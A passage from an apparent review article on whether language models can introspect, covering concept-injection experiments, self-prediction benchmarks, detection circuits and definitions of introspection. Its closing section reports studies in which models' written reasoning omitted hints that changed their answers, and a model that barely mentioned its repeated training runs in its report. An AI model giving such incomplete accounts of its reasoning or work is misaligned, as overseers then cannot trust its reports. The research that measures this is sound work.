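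A model may be able to predict its own behavior without second-order computation. If asked whether its reply would begin with a vowel, it could work out the start of the reply internally and check the first letter. That would be privileged access, but the model would be simulating its answer rather than examining a representation of it.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues reported what Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Each person had secret random weights between −100 and 100 for five features. The training data contained 5,000 choices but never the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature and compared the replies with the weights that their choices implied:

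| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports, new choices | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and models without the training gave reports that were essentially unrelated to the weights. Each report also came from a new conversation, so the models could not infer their weights by rereading their choices. However, training may have stored a fact such as "this person cares about ceiling height", which the models later recalled like any other fact, so the experiment doesn't show that they observed their decisions while making them.

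Introspect-Bench, a test by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, uses models without special training and forbids written reasoning. It has four tasks:

- predicting a given word of one's own future reply
- predicting which option one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- working out which of five similar questions led to one of one's own replies
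- guessing a secret word from clues that another copy of the model wrote

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021), but the advantage may be small. In the results table, "self introspection" averages 64.2%, while the scores listed for the ten models average 63.4%. The self-introspection score is higher on the first two tasks and lower on the other two. This comparison is rough because the table does not explain exactly what each row includes.

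In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual choices matched those choices more closely than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its future behaviour. But when they studied a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. This suggests a simpler explanation, that being asked for a prediction may just have made GPT-5.2 process the question more thoroughly.

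### Self-reports that need only the input

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own hidden states. They picked a direction in a model's hidden states, labelled sentences by how far their hidden states lay along it, and put labelled examples in the prompt. Models predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance.

Singh and colleagues showed that this does not require access to hidden states. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them, and these classifiers matched or beat the models. In another version, the direction separated moral from immoral acts, so a model could succeed by judging the acts themselves. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.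 This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the classifiers' success, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even with privileged access.

They found the same problem in a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict, in three categories, how strongly each answer appeared in their hidden states, and were right 42–54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50–57% of the time, so the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' scores. The comparison doesn't show which is the better predictor, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

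### A misleading prompt

The concept-injection experiment meets the first condition by design, since only the hidden states change. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that anyone has altered its states. They therefore added trials without injection, in which they used a strange prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with something, such as sushi, and had to mention it in every response.

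The original Claude model is not accessible outside Anthropic, so the study used five open-weight models instead. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. The other four often mistook a misleading prompt for an injection. The results were clearest for Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real one, 49% of trials with a misleading prompt and none of the ordinary trials.

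That mistake is partly understandable, because the models could only answer that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. A prompt that orders a model to think about sushi does put a thought in its mind, in a loose sense. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one wording of the instructions:

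| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected thought | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Misleading prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Llama did show a weak ability to tell the two apart. When it reported either kind of manipulation, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a misleading prompt. With another wording, it performed near chance.

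The layer may also matter. Singh and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 70B at layer 2 of 80, where the model detected injections most accurately, while Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through Claude. At layer 2, a hidden state is still close to the words of the input, so adding a concept there is much like adding a word to the prompt. It is less surprising that a model confuses the two there than it would be at layer 50. The results show that Lindsey's original test cannot distinguish awareness of an injection from a general sense that something is odd, but they do not show which of the two Claude has.

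### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false alarms in the trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

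The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a change but not what it is. On this account, a model gives the right name only because the injected vector makes it more likely to say that word.

Their other experiments support this. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with injections in later layers. Wrong guesses also came about 12 words into its replies, while right ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. The "apple" guesses alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that fails to identify most concepts could still identify a few.

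Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of the detections were spurious. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two cases, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of its replies. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that models seem able to introspect.

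*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that detect an injection. The model detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms when the experiment used a later layer and different instructions from those of Singh and colleagues. The detection circuit has two stages. Just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to particular kinds of change. These features suppress a smaller group of later features, called gates, which normally push the model to answer "No".

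To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their ordinary activity during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the software began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model's success at naming the concept fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Noticing an injected concept and naming it therefore seem to depend on largely different parts of the network.

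Before post-training, the same model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability to tell the difference first appeared in the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Macar and colleagues then trained a single vector that, when added to every Gemma computation, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without false alarms. They think the vector brings out an ability the model already has, though Singh and colleagues caution that training for a task may install a new mechanism.

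This circuit is more complicated than a rule that reports large values. The length of the injected vector did not explain which concepts Gemma detected, and for some pairs of concepts it detected changes in two exactly opposite directions. But a network of detectors that switches off a default "No" could still work without representing the model's states as its own. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate simulated from genuine introspection, or even to define the difference.

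### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a much weaker definition of introspection than Singh and colleagues. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They argue that Gemini's account of writing a poem about elephants does not meet this definition. The account describes reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do, and probably imitates how poets describe their work.

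In their positive example, they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature, the randomness setting, was high or low. Gemini cannot read this setting directly. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The report meets the definition because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

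However, any reader could have made the same inference from the sentences. Lindsey excludes such cases by requiring that the influence stay inside the model. Siyuan Song and colleagues require a self-report to be more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same or less computation. The temperature example meets neither standard, and it doesn't meet the definition of introspection used here. Comșa and Shanahan report that Gemini made mistakes, but they didn't measure how often it was right. Perfect accuracy would not change the disagreement over whether the example counts as introspection.

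A more radical objection is that no lasting subject exists that could introspect. At each turn, a model predicts what should follow a transcript, and a different model could take over the transcript and continue as if it had been the speaker all along. The "I" in "I was unsure earlier" may therefore not refer to any single entity. Comșa and Shanahan answer that producing one reply is unified enough to count as the work of one entity, so they kept the writing and the judgement in a single reply.

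In Lindsey's forced-word experiment, the model's claim about what it had meant to say depended on its hidden states from an earlier turn, not just on the transcript. A different model reading the same transcript would not have had those states. The model's report about its past can therefore be right or wrong about those earlier states, even if one denies that the model is a subject.

### Written reasoning

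The self-report users see most often is a reasoning model's written steps. These steps help produce the answer, but they may leave out something that influenced it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They added misleading cues to questions, such as worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints to the answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

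These results do not show whether the models had access to the cause of their answers. A model may have no record that a hint affected it, or it may have a record but not mention the hint because post-training favoured explanations that look like independent work. Newer models may behave differently. Written reasoning can disclose more than a model's final answer. For example, Fable 5 described its repeated training runs plainly in its reasoning but barely mentioned them in its report.

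### What experiments could settle

Experiments can't decide whether introspection includes drawing inferences from one's own text or recalling stored facts about one's preferences, or whether it requires a lasting subject. These questions depend on how we define the word. The second-order condition is also partly a matter of definition, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

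Experiments could test whether models detect injections specifically or anything odd. Anthropic could give Claude the three-option test, with injections at the layer where it detects them best. Researchers could also check whether Gemma's gates shut off under a misleading prompt, as they do after an injection. If the gates do, the circuit detects oddity in general. To test the large-value rule, researchers could make some hidden states larger without adding a concept, and add concepts to others without making them larger.

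The most important experiment for users would test reports about a state that arises in normal use. Suppose a model answers that Australia's capital is Sydney. Researchers could ask it which answer came second and how close it was, then compare the reply with the probabilities the model had computed. A second model, trained on the first one's past answers, would try to predict the same runner-up and gap. If the first model did better, it would have some privileged access to its own uncertainty. The researchers could then change the first model's hidden states to make "Canberra" more probable, but not probable enough to change the answer. If the model then reported a smaller gap, its report would depend on the internal state it described.
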